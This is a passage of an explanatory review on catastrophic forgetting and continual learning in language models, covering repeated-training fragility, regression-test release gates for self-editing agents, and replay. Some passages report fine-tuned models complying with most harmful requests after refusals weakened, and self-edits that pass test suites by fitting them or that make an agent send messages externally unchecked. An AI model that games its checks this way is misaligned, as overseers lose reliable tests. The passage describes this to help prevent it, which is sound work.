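The drilled model had the highest score before the later stage and by far the lowest afterwards. The fresh-solution model trained on the same few problems equally often and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts.

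On this model, three passes through the solutions caused almost no fragility, five caused some, and eight caused a lot. In one of the harsher tests, two other models, a larger Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, showed damage after only three passes, so it is hard to name a safe number.

The size of the loss also varied widely between runs. Sheikh repeated the design with other sets of solutions and, in two of the three repeats, new starting adapters. In the harsher instruction test, the four drilled models lost 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points more than their once-trained counterparts. None of Sheikh's measurements before the later stage predicted which model would lose most, so the experiments establish that drilled models lose more, but not how much more.

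A score from the end of training can't rule out this kind of weakness. Harmon and colleagues' low forgetting figure for LIMO, for example, comes from a test before any further training. LIMO may not have this weakness, since its developers trained all of its weights and Sheikh trained only adapters. Checking would require training the model further and testing it again, as Sheikh recommends. A team could do this on a copy before release.

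### Why a new adapter helped

People often download a model whose weights already include the first adapter's changes, then train a new adapter on top. Sheikh tried this with the drilled model and expected it to lose at least 5 points more than the once-trained model after the pass through everyday instructions, but it lost 0.2 points more (95% interval −2.0 to 2.5). Training all the weights for one pass, at a lower learning rate, also did little harm.

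The way adapters work may explain the difference. If an update changes an adapter's two matrices, U and V, by ΔU and ΔV, the product added to the weights changes by approximately

U · ΔV + ΔU · V

The same step therefore has a larger effect when U and V are larger. Suppose U and V are single numbers instead of matrices, both equal to 1, and an update adds 0.01 to each. Their product rises by about 0.02. If U were 2, the same update would raise the product by about 0.03.

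Drilling had roughly doubled the size of U. Later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far as those of the model trained only once, on a measure that left out the final output layer. With new adapters, which always start with U at zero, the two models' weights moved almost equally far.

This account is incomplete, and Sheikh did not test it by changing the size of U directly. In the harsher instruction test, the drilled model lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model even with a new adapter, although that result comes from one run. The drilled weights may themselves be fragile, and the old adapter may amplify the damage.

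### Where the predictions failed

Sheikh registered 87 predictions before running the relevant experiments, and 24 of the predictions failed at least in part. Twelve of the failures came from an exploratory arithmetic task. Others limit how far the main result extends. Sheikh predicted that replay would at least halve the damage in both harsher tests, but it fell just short in one of them.

Sheikh also looked for a case where reasoning training improves the model, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became less accurate after training on solutions from a stronger model. One pass of training on the everyday instructions then did so much damage that the experiment could not isolate the effect of repetition. Even in a copy without reasoning training, mathematical accuracy fell from 69.6% to 25.3%. The same instructions had not harmed the 9-billion-parameter base model, so a later training stage that is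 safe for one model may not be safe for another.

Results also differed for a skill the model lacked. Sheikh taught the 9-billion-parameter model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited length. It had originally solved 0.2% of these problems. The drilled version reached 37.9%, the fresh-solution version 58.1% and the once-trained version 66.3%. After 60 updates on everyday instructions, their scores fell to 26.6%, 38.7% and 50.8%. Repetition had mainly made learning worse. All three versions were fragile, and none scored above 0.5% after the harsher instruction test.

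### Suppressed and erased abilities

A low score can mean that an ability has been *suppressed* or *erased*. The weights still support a suppressed ability, but the model no longer uses it under ordinary conditions. The model would have to learn an erased ability again. Suppression and erasure both produce wrong answers, so to find out which has occurred, a team has to try to recover the ability.

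The simplest way to try to recover a lost ability is to change how the model answers. After the harsher instruction test, none of Sheikh's 9-billion-parameter models opened its reasoning block unprompted, and accuracy without help fell to between 22% and 34%. Opening the block for the base and once-trained models restored their accuracy to about 95%, so these models could still reason.

Even with the block opened, the drilled model often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Sheikh then added the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too soon or gave no final answer. This recovered 41% of its extra loss after the harsher instruction test but only 6.5% after the puzzle test. By a criterion Sheikh had fixed in advance, these results meant the model had lost the ability itself.

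Retraining showed that this conclusion was wrong. Sheikh trained the damaged models a little more on reasoning problems that none of them had seen. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved after each number of updates.

| Updates | Drilled, after instruction test | Drilled, after puzzle test | Once-trained, after instruction test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59.3 | 22.5 | 94.7 |
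| 1 | 84.7 | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

Five updates, using 160 worked solutions in total, closed 97% to 98% of the gap between the drilled model and the once-trained model. The same training barely changed the once-trained model, so the solutions were not simply making every model better at mathematics. Sheikh also tested examples that showed how to reason but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these closed the gap equally well, so the drilled model had not lost its mathematical ability.

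These results agree with older evidence that networks can quickly relearn what they appear to have forgotten. However, the results only cover reasoning that the base model already had, so a newly taught skill, such as multiplication in base 7, might not return as easily.

For refusals, Cao and colleagues looked for a suppressed ability inside the model instead of retraining it. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds at least 97% as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

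The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the model begins its answer. The probes there kept a median of 38% of the original separation in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless ones.

Fine-tuning seems to have left the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in place but changed how it affects the answer. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sheikh's retraining, because a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources. On those requests, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the surviving distinction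 could restore refusals.

The difference affects how a team should repair a model. If an ability is suppressed, the team can try a different prompt or a few updates on related examples before training for longer. If the team retrains the model, it should also train an undamaged version on the same examples, as Sheikh did. Otherwise it can't tell whether the old ability has returned or the model has learned it anew.

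## Regression tests that record and protect earlier abilities

To record what earlier versions could do, a team can start with an ordinary log of each task's input, the steps the model took, its answer and whether the answer was right. A developer picks out successes that later versions must repeat and writes a test for each one. The team keeps these tests as a *regression suite*. The suite becomes a *release gate* when the team adds a rule for accepting a candidate update, sending it back or rejecting it based on its test results. The anchors in Kang and colleagues' harness experiments were a small suite of this kind.

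### The rule matters as much as the tests

Many agents that rewrite their own skills adopt any edit that raises the average score on a set of test tasks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that, across five benchmarks and four models, edits accepted under this rule broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent had been solving.

The rule also accepts edits that score well by chance. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 edits, none of which improves the agent, and each edit changes the result on 16 of 100 test tasks at random. The number of tasks fixed minus the number broken then has a standard deviation of 4. The best of the 20 will appear to gain about 7 tasks on average, and the gate will adopt it.

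The gate in *SAGE* runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and applies a one-sided McNemar's test to the tasks whose results changed. The test calculates how often a result at least as good would occur if each change were equally likely to be a fix or a break. An edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks none passes, because this would happen only 0.4% of the time. An edit that fixes five and breaks three fails, because at least five fixes in eight changes would happen 36% of the time. A team can also count each broken task as λ times as bad as a fixed task is good. Fixes must then reliably make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of the changes, which is two-thirds when λ is 2. A separate limit caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

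With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, this gate reduced the share of broken tasks from 36.5% to zero. A gate that rejects every edit would also break nothing, so the final score matters too. It was 48.78 with this gate and 34.15 under the ordinary rule. The stricter test rejects some real improvements. For example, an edit that fixes four tasks and breaks none fails at the 5% level, because that result has a 6% probability of arising by chance.

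### Self-Regression-Test, step by step

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller system in *Self-Regression-Test*. It builds a test suite for each of an agent's skills and uses that suite to judge every later edit. The model's weights stay fixed.

For each skill, the system first stores up to 64 *trajectories*, which are complete records of tasks where the agent used that skill. Each contains the input, every tool call, the final answer, the verdict and the version of the skill. The system picks them by reservoir sampling, which gives every past use an equal chance of being kept.

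A language model then reads the successes and failures and writes eight tests of three kinds:

- *Outcome* tests check that the agent still reaches a verified answer, allowing for harmless differences such as wording.
- *Trace* tests check the steps, for example that the agent still cleans its data before passing them to a tool.
- *Negative* tests forbid a mistake that the agent made in an earlier failure.

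Each test rewords an old task and is labeled "critical" or "warning". A program checks the result where it can, and five language-model judges vote where the meaning of an answer matters.

When an optimiser proposes an edit, the system freezes the suite and runs the edited skill on it. If the skill passes every test, the system commits the edit. If the critical tests it fails make up more than half of the suite, the system rejects the edit and keeps the old version. Otherwise, the optimiser can try to repair the edit up to three times, using the failed input, the expected behaviour and the agent's actual behaviour. The system runs each repaired version on the same frozen tests and rejects the edit if any failures remain after the last attempt.

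Yi and colleagues illustrate trace tests with a skill that removes duplicate passages from search results before ranking them. An edit installs a better ranking method but drops that first step. The answers still match on inputs without duplicates, so outcome tests pass. A trace test fails, so the optimiser restores the missing step, and the agent keeps the better ranking method.

To close a gap that earlier experiments exposed, the system lets an agent delete a skill only if the remaining skills can still pass that skill's tests, even if the agent has rarely used it lately. New skills have no history, so the system admits them without tests. It writes new test suites every 50 rounds, using only trajectories from the accepted version, and discards any new test that this version fails.

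### What the tests preserved

Yi and colleagues added the system to four existing methods of revising skills and ran each on three benchmarks. Across the 12 combinations, the tests raised accuracy on held-out old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Testing added about 14% to the running time in the default setting and 11.4% to 16.4% across the combinations.

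The table shows one combination, in which the SkillRL method revises skills on Lifelong AgentBench with Yu and colleagues' penalty on changing skills.

| Protection | Loss on old tasks, points | Accuracy on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Replay | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Penalty on change, weak | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| Penalty on change, strong | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| Self-Regression-Test | 7.3 | 60.9% |

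The strong penalty protects old tasks almost as well as the tests do, but it discourages every large change, including useful ones. A test suite blocks only changes that break something it checks.

Repair accounts for most of the difference on new tasks. When the system could only accept or reject edits, it lost 7.6 points on old tasks, but its new-task accuracy fell to 57.7% because it discarded twice as many edits. Without negative tests, the loss on old tasks rose to 11.4 points.

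Keeping the tests between updates saved running time. Writing a fresh suite for every edit worked equally well, with a loss of 7.1 points, but added 23.1% to the running time. When fresh suites had the same testing budget as the kept tests, the loss rose to 8.9 points. Freezing the tests during repair had a clearer benefit. Of the versions the system accepted after a repair, 9% did worse on old tasks when the suite stayed frozen, compared with 24% when a model that could see the candidate wrote new tests.

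Yi and colleagues also replayed 204 past changes to a public collection of skills, most of which people had written. Twenty-three of the changes had later needed a fix because they broke older behaviour. The gate would have rejected 16 of the 204 changes, including 7 of the 23, so a rejection was a useful warning. But it would have approved 12 of the 23, about half, without flagging a problem.

### How much a passing suite guarantees

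A simple bound relates the possible damage to the share of old tasks that the tests cover. Suppose there are n equally important old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and the suite covers a share C of them. Assume that any version which passes the suite does at least as well as before on every covered task. The loss on those tasks is then at most zero. Each of the other (1 − C)n tasks can lose at most 1, so

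average loss ≤ [0 + (1 − C)n] / n = 1 − C

If the suite covers 86% of old tasks, an accepted update can lower the average by at most 14 points.

The bound's main assumption is that passing a test guarantees success on every task the test covers. Yi and colleagues count a task as covered if it belongs to the same behaviour group as a test input, but a skill can handle the test input correctly and still fail the task. The bound also assumes that only one skill changes at a time, and it requires estimating C from a sample of old tasks. If a covered task still fails with probability ε, the bound on the expected loss becomes 1 − C + εC.

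In the SkillRL experiment on Lifelong AgentBench, the test suites covered 86% of the old tasks. An accepted edit reduced the score on 4.0% of covered tasks and 18% of uncovered ones. With ε = 0.04, the bound on the loss is about 17 points, but the edits reduced the score on only about 6% of all old tasks, because most uncovered tasks kept their scores. Covered tasks still accounted for 58% of the total loss because there were so many more of them.

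If the tests never change, the bound applies to any number of updates, because every version has to pass the same tests. Once someone replaces a test, the task it protected may no longer be tested. After the final refresh, 78% of the groups of behaviour that the suites protected at the start still had a test.

The number of tests sets another limit. Suppose a candidate passes 300 independent tests drawn at random from the tasks that users rely on. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

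(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that passes all 300 tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. When every test passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a team that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000. If the 300 tests are ten rewordings each of 30 tasks, and the rewordings pass or fail together, the limit rises to 9.5%. With eight independent tests, it is 31%. The eight tests for each skill in *Self-Regression-Test* are not a random sample, so the 31% limit doesn't apply to them exactly, but it shows how little passing so few tests can establish.

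### Fixed and moving reference versions

A gate that tolerates small losses must also limit how they add up. Suppose each release may lose 1% of the old-task score relative to its predecessor. After 20 releases that each use the full allowance, the score is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

of its original value, a loss of 18%. No single comparison shows a loss above 1%. If the gate instead compares every release with the same fixed reference version, the total loss can't exceed 1%, apart from measurement error.

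A moving set of tests has a similar weakness. The gate in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) requires an agent to improve on the current batch of tasks without getting worse on recent batches by more than a set tolerance. The gate does not directly protect an ability that users last needed before those batches.

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, use a fixed reference and a separate limit for each category of task. They work at BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, on an agent that audits documents in mortgage applications. Their gate admits a candidate only if, in every category,

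candidate's pass rate ≥ (1 − ε) × reference version's pass rate

The default tolerance ε is 5%. If the reference moved with each edit, a category could lose 40% of its score over ten edits at that tolerance. The categories are routine cases, cases where the agent tends to invent facts, and unusual cases that the bank's policies don't explicitly cover. In one run, the gate rejected four of nine candidates for losing too much in one category, although each was more accurate overall and cheaper than a version the search had kept.

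It is unclear whether the limit improved the final agent. Accuracy on new cases was 76.2% with a 5% tolerance, 74.8% with zero tolerance and 74.3% without the limit, and the margins of error overlap widely. This comparison used only 40 cases to develop the agent, or about 13 per category, so failing one case it had previously passed could exceed the 5% tolerance.

The score also hides some losses, because it counts a case as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in three falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%, which is within the tolerance.

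A fixed reference does not protect anything the agent learns after the reference is set. An agent that starts at 80%, rises to 90% and drops back to 80% still passes. Shu and colleagues therefore add the cases that each maintenance run resolves to a permanent pool, and test later candidates on a sample from it. They replayed four 15-day periods of production feedback with and without the pool. Accuracy on all the cases seen so far fell from 85.7% to 70% without the pool but stayed near 84% with it. The final difference was 13.8 points (95% interval 10 to 18). The agent learned each period's new cases about equally well either way. On cases it had never seen, the pool's advantage was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

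### Testing on data the optimiser has not seen

An optimiser can learn the answers to any tests it works from, so many gates use separate data. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, divide an agent's practice tasks into two sets. The agent rewrites its instructions after working through one set, and the gate scores the new instructions on the other. The system keeps the best version and replaces it only with one that scores higher. It starts with no added instructions, so if no rewrite scores higher, it returns the original agent.

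On WebShop, a simulated online store, every rewrite lowered the score on the separate tasks, so the system kept the original agent, which scored 0.437 on the final test. Another method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites an agent's notes without this check, and its agent scored 0.136. These are different methods, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gate more directly on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They ran their system without the gate, letting it choose instructions using the same tasks it had learned from. It scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the final test, so the first score was badly inflated. The gated version scored 67.3% on the final test, so the gap is not evidence that removing the gate harmed the agent.

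Their gate also checks only an average. In the main ALFWorld experiment, overall success rose from 64.6% to 69.3%, but it fell from 80.0% to 73.5% on tasks that involved cleaning an object. The gate accepted a change that seems to have weakened an old ability, although the data were new to the optimiser.

A gate that tests changes on separate data also needs a sensible threshold. In *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026), a repair to an agent's instructions raised accuracy by 18 points on the questions used to write it, but by only 4 on others. The gate accepted any repair that did not lower the score on the other questions. In one of five trials, it accepted several repairs whose effects were within the noise, and the final gain was 1 point.

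### Searching under a no-regression constraint

An optimiser can also apply the tests while it searches, so that it never builds on an edit that breaks older behaviour. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares one such system, RELAI-VCL, with two that lack this constraint, GEPA and Meta Harness. Each system optimised the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then optimised again after 10 more tasks were added. Each agent attempted every task twice, and the table shows the number of successful attempts.

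| Agent | First 12 tasks, of 24 attempts | All 22 tasks before second round, of 44 | All 22 tasks after second round, of 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not optimised | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

RELAI-VCL led the next system by two attempts at every stage. That difference can come from a single task, and the agents' random variation could easily produce it. GEPA's apparent failure to transfer to new tasks, where it did worse than the original agent, depends on one attempt. GEPA's prompt is more convincing evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly by adding lessons about particular tasks.

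The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the constraint either, because RELAI-VCL could change more parts of the harness than its rivals and the experimenters did not run it without the constraint. Meta Harness would have avoided losing four successes in its second round if it had kept the old harness, because every new candidate did worse than the existing agent.

All three experimenters work for RELAI.ai, the company that makes the winning system. Feizi founded the company, according to Feizi's university page, *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company offers its continual-learning engine to businesses. The team has published the optimised agents, so others can repeat the test with more tasks and attempts.

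### Outdated tests and wrong records

A test suite that never changes gradually stops matching what people use. When Yi and colleagues kept their original tests throughout, coverage of the old tasks was 71% and the loss on those tasks was 10.6 points. When they refreshed the tests every 50 rounds, coverage was 86% and the loss was 7.3 points.

A test can also preserve a mistake. Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, then proposed the right fixes. The regression tests blocked 31% of the fixes for contradicting the recorded outputs. Retiring a test when a known correct answer contradicted it reduced the share of blocked fixes to 8%, but this can't help when the supposedly correct answer is wrong.

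The program that runs the tests may be faulty too. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested a video model by showing it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, under four settings. Their scoring code had been averaging in empty entries. Correcting it raised accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the overall result on 11 of 506 tests. Another revision of the scoring method raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results. Accuracy rose partly because more tests ended in a tie and dropped out of the calculation, even though correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226. The model did not change, so a team that changes its scoring code has to rerun the reference version before comparing a candidate with it.

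### Fallible judges and random failures

Language-model judges pass some harmful edits and block some harmless ones. Yi and colleagues tested their gate on 300 edits of each kind. With GPT-5.1 as the only judge, the gate passed 16% of the harmful edits and blocked 14% of the harmless ones. A panel of five judges from three model families reduced these rates to 11% and 8%. For all five agents they tried, results were worst when the same model ran the agent and wrote its tests, probably because it missed the same problems in both roles.

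Random failures can make a gate reject good updates. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that rejected changes to an agent's memory had broken old tasks no more often than random variation would. In a later run without the gate enforced, all three updated versions beat the original by 14.5 to 18.0 points on a separate fixed test, even though the gate's tests had scored two of them 10.4 and 6.2 points below the previous version. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) likewise found that adding safeguards to the choice of updates changed which errors occurred but did not make the choice a better predictor of performance on new tasks. Repeating each test would address random failures more directly than a stricter rule would.

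### Fitting the suite

An optimiser that is given the tests an edit failed can fix only those cases. To measure this, Yi and colleagues hid reworded versions of their tests from it. Skills passed 96.1% of the visible tests and 90.3% of the hidden ones. When the tests instead required an exact match with an old answer, the figures were 97.2% and 71.0%. Skills that needed more repairs did worse on unseen related tasks, passing 85.6% after three repairs compared with 91.8% after none.

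Some harmful edits pass because the suite has too few tests. One edit narrowed a skill's trigger to a single customer, and none of the skill's eight tests involved anyone else. The gate missed 14% of over-narrow edits, more than any other kind of harm. With 12 tests per skill, it missed 9%. Even a hidden test set loses its value if a team checks it before every release and keeps the version that scores best, because the choice then depends on chance results on those particular tests.

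### Edits that fail together

Two edits can each pass their own tests and still conflict. Yi and colleagues examined 180 cases in which an agent edited two skills that shared a piece of code in the same round. When each skill had its own test suite, both skills still worked in 71.2% of cases, one broke in 19.9% and both broke in 8.9%. Adding a joint test after both edits raised the share in which both worked to 81.6% and added 2.3 points to the running time. The joint test caught a smaller share of the conflicts when the agent edited five skills at once, and it often missed faults that depended on the order in which skills read and wrote shared memory.

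The team has to run the gate on the exact combination it will release, including the prompts and tools, because testing each change alone is not enough, as was the case with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Even then, the gate can test only what it can safely repeat. When Yi and colleagues planted edits that made an agent send something externally before checking it, their gate missed 47% of those edits. Rejecting a later version can't undo a message that the agent has already sent.

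## Replaying stored examples from earlier data

In replay, the team keeps examples of earlier data and mixes some of them into its training batches. This changes the update itself, whereas a release gate can only reject a harmful one. According to the survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), replay is one of the most common methods in practical incremental training, although storage, privacy and the fidelity of the replayed data limit it.

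### How replay changes an update

Let the replay share r be the fraction of each batch that comes from the store, and let L_stored be the average loss on the stored examples. Training then minimises

(1 − r) · L_now + r · L_stored

Dividing by 1 − r does not change which weights are best, so this is equivalent to minimising

L_now + [r/(1 − r)] · L_stored

This is the objective that includes the old-task loss, with λ = r/(1 − r) and L_stored as an estimate of that loss. A replay share of 20% gives λ = 0.25, and a share of 50% gives λ = 1. In the one-weight example, a 20% share would lower the old-task loss from 1 to 0.64 and raise the loss on the current buffer from 0 to 0.04.

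The example with two weights shows how replay changes a single step. After the first step, the new loss has a gradient of (−0.9, −0.9). Adding the old-task gradient of (1, 0.01) with λ = 1 gives (0.1, −0.89). The next step barely changes a, the weight that most affects the old-task loss, but moves b almost as far as it would without replay. The old-task loss falls from 0.051 to 0.042 instead of rising to 0.182, and the new loss falls from 0.81 to 0.74 instead of to 0.66.

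Replay can only correct damage that has started to raise the loss on the stored examples. The old-task loss began at its minimum, so replay would not have changed the first step.

The protection also depends on how well those examples represent the old tasks. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, describe them as the only accessible proxy for data from past tasks. If the store has no examples of an ability, that ability has zero weight in the objective, just as in a myopic update. With a small store, the model also sees the same examples many times. If each batch replays 200 examples from a store of 1,000, each example returns every five steps on average. The model may start to memorise them, and L_stored then underestimates the loss on the rest of the old data.

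### Choosing what to store

Suppose the store has room for M examples. The standard way to fill it from a stream of unknown length is *reservoir sampling*, which Jeffrey Vitter published in 1985. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) sets out the algorithm:

1. Put the first M examples into the M places.
2. For each later example, number n in the stream, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
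3. If the number is M or less, replace the example in that place with the new one. Otherwise, discard the new one.

Example n enters the store with probability M/n. An example that is already there loses its place only if the draw produces the number of that place, which happens with probability 1/n. If it was in the store with probability M/(n − 1) before the draw, the probability afterwards is

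M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n

Early and late examples therefore have the same chance of being in the store at any moment. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) points out that this makes the store equivalent to a random sample of everything seen so far.

A random sample copies the proportions of the stream, which is a problem for rare abilities. With 1,000 places and a stream of one million, each example has a 0.1% chance of being in the store at the end. An ability that appears in 500 examples has an expected 0.5 places, and the chance that it has none is

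(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The store would need about 6,000 places for a 95% chance of keeping even one of the 500. Examples of an ability that was once common can also become rare in the store. If one task supplied the first 10,000 examples and never appeared again, its examples would fill the whole store at first but take up only about 10 places at the end.

The usual remedy is to give each task a quota of places in the store. Shah and colleagues divide the places equally, so with 20 tasks and 1,000 places, each task gets 50, however rare it is. Common tasks lose places as a result, and one that makes up half the stream drops from about 500 to 50. Equal quotas also require the team to know the number of tasks in advance, and most of the store stays empty when only a few tasks have arrived.

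*Rethinking Experience Replay* proposes *balanced reservoir sampling*, which avoids both problems. It admits new examples at the same rate as ordinary reservoir sampling, but each one replaces an example from the class with the most stored examples. If the 500 rare examples are spread evenly through the stream, about four should enter, and they stay as long as another class has more. The chance of having none falls from 61% to about 2%. But if all 500 arrive near the end, each has only about a 0.1% chance of entering, and the chance of having none is again about 61%. A team that wants to protect a new and rare ability should therefore admit all its examples until they fill a quota, and only then sample at random within that quota.

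Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, tested balanced storage on image classifiers trained on a stream of 100 classes. The classes arrived in groups of ten, and the most common class in each group was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Balanced storage raised final accuracy by 1.86 percentage points, from about 9.4%. Accuracy was low because the networks started from scratch and saw each new image once. When all classes were equally common, balanced storage made no clear difference.

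Rare classes can be underrepresented again when the program draws examples from the store. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) explains that if common classes fill most of a batch, they also dominate its gradient. When Dai and colleagues kept ordinary reservoir storage but drew equally from every class, accuracy rose by 1.80 points, almost as much as with balanced storage.

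Quotas require someone to label the examples and decide which categories matter. The team can start with the categories in its regression suite, but it should store different examples from the ones it tests on.

Other methods try to find valuable examples without labels, with mixed results:

- *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) improved on reservoir sampling by up to 15% in a test with handwritten digits, mainly when the early tasks had few examples.
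- *SuRe* (2025) stores the examples that most surprise a language model, but this did not always beat a random choice of the same size.
- *CARES* (2026) tries to balance two risks. A rule that spreads its choices widely may store too many isolated examples, while a rule that favours typical ones stores near-duplicates.

An isolated example may show a rare ability or be an error in the data, and one cannot tell which from its position alone. The number of stored examples may matter more than the rule for selecting them, as Yi and colleagues found for the stored trajectories their system uses to write regression tests.

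### Choosing which examples to replay

A batch has room for only a few stored examples. Choosing them at random is simple and keeps L_stored an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole store.

Replaying only data related to the tasks being improved can preserve other abilities less well than replaying data from all tasks. *RECALL* (2026) compared the two approaches in a model that controls a robot. The success rate on the retained tasks was 90.0% when replay drew on the whole set of ten tasks, but 83.6% when it drew only on data relevant to the tasks being improved. Adding a penalty on weight changes did not reliably make up for the missing data.

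Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, instead looked for the examples that the next update would harm most. Their method first takes a trial step on the new batch alone. It then scores each candidate from the store:

score = loss after the trial step − loss before it

The program discards the trial step and replays the highest-scoring examples together with the new batch. For a short step, each stored example's score is approximately the slope term from the earlier formula, calculated for that example. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble the new ones but have different labels. For instance, while a network learned to tell 8s from 9s, the method replayed old 4s and 7s that looked like 9s.

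This score differs from difficulty. Suppose the trial step raises the loss on one stored example from 0.2 to 0.9 and on another from 2.0 to 2.1. The second example is harder, but the update would raise the loss on the first by seven times as much.

Aljundi and colleagues compared the method with random replay on small image sets. For each batch of ten new images, they scored 50 stored images and replayed ten of them. The table gives final accuracy and forgetting as percentages.

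| Image set and store | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, most interfered | Forgetting, random | Forgetting, most interfered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits in five tasks, 50 per class | 82.1 | 87.6 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 per class | 27.5 | 29.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 per class | 41.3 | 47.6 | 23.3 | 17.4 |
| MiniImagenet, 100 per class | 24.7 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 18.0 |

The method helped much less with a small store, which offered fewer examples to choose from. It also needs an extra gradient and many extra loss calculations at every step, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

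### Spaced review

Flashcard programs address a similar problem in human learners by showing a card again soon after a mistake and waiting longer after each success. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied a well-known rule of this kind, SuperMemo-2, to training language models.

Their program keeps a due date for every old and new example. When an example is due, the program scores it from 0 to 5 based on the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. An example that scores below 3 counts as forgotten and is due again at the next step. Otherwise, the interval is one step after the first success and six after the second. After that, each interval is the previous one multiplied by an *ease factor*, which starts at 2.5. An example that always scores 4 returns at intervals of 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps. Scores above 4 raise the ease factor,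 and scores below 4 reduce it. The program calculates the score from the loss before the weight update, so the score shows how well the model had retained the example.

Atreya and colleagues trained two small models on recent Wikipedia text while replaying older text, with a target replay share of 20%. They compared spaced review with random replay and with a rule that always picks the examples with the highest perplexity. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, answered correctly.

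| Training | Old text | New text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Random replay | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Highest perplexity first | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Spaced review | 49.0% | about 20% |

Spaced review helped the model retain far more earlier knowledge than the other methods did, but choosing examples by perplexity taught it much more of the new text. Average accuracy over old and new questions was similar, at 34.6% for spaced review and 33.1% for perplexity. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on old questions was 51.6% with spaced review and 46.2% with random replay. Spaced review took only 3.5% longer to run than random replay.

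The size of these effects is doubtful because they may partly reflect the form of TinyLlama's answers instead of its knowledge. The questions follow MMLU's four-option format, so random guessing would score about 25%. Several of TinyLlama's results are far below that, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form.

The effect of the replay share is also hard to explain. In a separate series of runs with spaced review, accuracy on old questions was 23.6% with a 5% share, 49.6% with a 20% share and 23.4% with a 35% share. Replaying more of the old text should not halve accuracy on it. The 20% share may have done best because other settings happened to suit it, so these runs are not enough to recommend 20% in general.

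Random replay sharply lowered the Llama model's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 77.6% to 38.8% after training on new text alone, and to 6.8% with random replay. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 53.9% to 44.3% with new text alone and to 8.4% with random replay. With spaced review, the model kept nearly all of its original performance on both. Atreya and colleagues don't know why random replay did so much harm, and they trained each version only once. The same model still scored 50.0% on MMLU, down from 57.5%. Tests of mathematics and reasoning usually require a written solution, while MMLU can be scored from the probabilities of the four options, so the model may have lost its ability to write out answers more than its ability to reason. Random replay reduced losses in most of the other experiments,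 so this case doesn't show that it is generally harmful, but a team that adds replay should test abilities unrelated to the old or new data.

### When old examples return

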